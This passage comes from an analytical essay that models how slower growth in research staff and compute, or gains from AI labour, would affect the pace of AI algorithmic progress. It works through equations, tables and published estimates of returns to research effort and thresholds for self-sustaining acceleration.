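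OpenAI's revenue projections also imply a slowdown. The company expected revenue of $100–125 billion in 2029, up from a projected $12.7 billion in 2025. That is growth of 1.7x to 1.8x a year, compared with 3.2x a year previously.

OpenAI has since slightly exceeded its projection, with revenue of $13 billion in 2025, and it has raised the $110 billion. Neither is a revised forecast for research, because OpenAI said the new investment was meant to meet demand for its products. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was still growing 3x a year, which is consistent with a slowdown that would become visible only around 2028.

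### What slower growth in effort would do

Suppose research effort has been doubling and algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, so that r is 1.58. Suppose effort growth then drops to 1.2x a year, about the rate for the whole field. The effect on progress can be calculated from the equation for r. If λ is 1, β is 1/1.58, or 0.63.

1. In log points, effort growth falls from 0.69 to 0.18 a year. Progress eventually settles at r times the new rate: 1.58 × 0.18 = 0.29 log points, or about 1.3x a year.
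2. On the way there, the growth rate of efficiency, g, changes by g × (0.18 − 0.63g) per year. It starts at 1.10, which makes this change negative.
3. Solving that equation gives 1/g = 3.46 − 2.55/1.2ᵗ, where t is the number of years since the slowdown began.
4. After three years, 1.2ᵗ is 1.73, so 1/g is 1.98 and g is 0.50 log points. Progress is still about 1.65x a year.

If researchers duplicate more of each other's work, λ is lower and the decline takes longer. The table compares the two cases, keeping r at 1.58.

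| Years after the slowdown | Progress per year if λ = 1 | Progress per year if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| 1 | 2.1x | 2.4x |
| 3 | 1.65x | 1.9x |
| 5 | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| 10 | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| Eventually | 1.3x | 1.3x |

The decline is gradual because the company keeps the large staff it has hired. That staff can still find many improvements, but they get harder to find, and the staff no longer grows fast enough to compensate. With λ equal to 1, efficiency rises about 20-fold in the first five years. It would have risen 243-fold without the slowdown, and only about 4-fold if progress had dropped immediately to its final rate.

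This calculation treats staff as the only input. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, compute has two thirds of the weight and r is 0.96. With those values, a fall in staff growth from 2.3x to 1.2x would eventually reduce progress only from 3x to 2.4x a year, as long as compute kept growing at its old rate. Halving the growth rate of compute instead, in log points, would reduce progress to 2x.

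### Slower growth in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how OpenAI's projected compute slowdown would affect AI capabilities. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks an AI model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

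In this model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experiment compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon.

The projection uses OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate, and continues the 2029–2030 growth rate after 2030. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

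The model leaves out researchers' labour, but adding it changes the result only slightly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their formula gives labour a weight of 0.67, but in Ho and Whitfill's estimates that is the weight of compute. Swapping the weights would bring the result closer to 50%.

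Since then, time horizons have grown faster than the trend in the forecast. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months and extrapolate that AI will be able to do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. If they are right, AI will reach a one-month time horizon before or around the time OpenAI's compute growth slows, and the slowdown will delay only tasks longer than that. Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge that they rule out acceleration from AI labour by making compute the only input to research.

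### Whether AI labour could replace new staff

If research staff grew only 1.2x a year, AI would have to raise each researcher's output 1.67x a year to keep research labour doubling. The technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 reported a gain of about 1.54x over the previous year and expected 1.25x over the next. With staff growth of 1.2x, labour would grow 1.85x in the first year and 1.5x in the second. AI could therefore replace much of the lost growth for a while, but replacing all of it would require larger gains than those workers expected.

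The number of AI workers is unlikely to limit the growth of research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. That is enough to do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate leaves no compute for customers and assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

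Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else held progress back. They use a λ of 1.4, which comes from Ho and Whitfill's data, although Ho and Whitfill considered values above 1 unrealistic. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r lengthens the time to almost two years.

Full automation isn't necessary for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate comes from a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

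r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per log point of efficiency)

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7 on Epoch AI's capability index, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The rough estimate so far is 9% per point, and several of the inputs are guesses or loose substitutes.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
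| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year | Models released up to 2023, pretraining only |
| Growth in research staff | 3x a year | Top of a 2–3x range that counts all employees |
| Growth in experiment compute | 3x a year | Rounded from the growth of AI chips worldwide |
| Growth in AI labour | Left out | No public data on spending |
| Index points per log point of efficiency | 6.5 | The relation between compute and index scores |
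| Effect of an index point on effort | 9% | A staff poll, assuming no benefit in February 2025 |

The last input is the weakest, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. The figure of 6.5 is better measured, but using it here assumes that a more efficient method raises capability as much as an equivalent increase in compute. That assumption would not hold for methods whose benefits depend on scale.

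The threshold also depends on what counts as effort. If staff are the only input and r is 1.58, the threshold falls to about 10% per point, just above the estimated 9%. If compute counts too, the threshold is 15%, and the estimate falls to about 3% because the 9% applies only to labour.

Averaging over the whole period could hide a recent increase in the effect per point. Suppose AI doubled researchers' output over the first 10 of the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and doubled it again over the last 6. Each of the last 6 points would then have raised output by about 12%, which is between the 10% and 15% thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to keep rising.

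Chan and colleagues also suggest estimating the effect from spending. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) implies that an extra index point is equivalent to roughly 15–30% more AI labour. Multiplying this by AI labour's share of costs gives the rise in total effort, so with a share of 10%, a point would add only 1.5–3%. Even at 30% more labour per point, AI labour would have to make up half of the research budget to reach the 15% threshold. Chan and colleagues nevertheless think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues' paper for this, so it is not a separate estimate.

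### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli reaches a less definite conclusion with a model that separates efficiency gains, which let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, from capability gains, which let AI do a larger share of research tasks. In this model, a lasting acceleration requires both. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that only people can do would limit the pace of research, and if only capability improved, a fixed amount of AI labour would be spread over more and more tasks.

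For each kind, a measure of returns must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the r of 1.07 from the earlier comparison, only just above the threshold. Capability returns are much higher, at 3.45, and take more steps to calculate:

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this to better software, because the acceleration must work without extra compute.
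2. Long tasks make up a predictable share of research work, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
3. Together these imply that the share of work that only people can do shrinks by 1.16 log points a year.
4. Dividing by the growth of research staff (0.86) and by 0.39, which reflects how poorly progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, gives about 3.45.

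The 60% in step 2 is the most fragile number. Tadepalli fitted it to only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. Lowering the cutoff to one hour reduces the estimate to about 30% and the returns on capability to about 1.4, which is still enough. Efficiency is therefore the likelier obstacle, and returns on efficiency were lower than returns on capability in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations.

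Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. This is compatible with the finding that AI currently adds too little to research, because Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if the measured trends continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the latest gains are already large enough. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. Counting it in past research effort, as Ho and Whitfill do, raises effort growth from 0.86 to 1.15 log points a year and lowers efficiency returns to 0.80, which is too low for a lasting acceleration.
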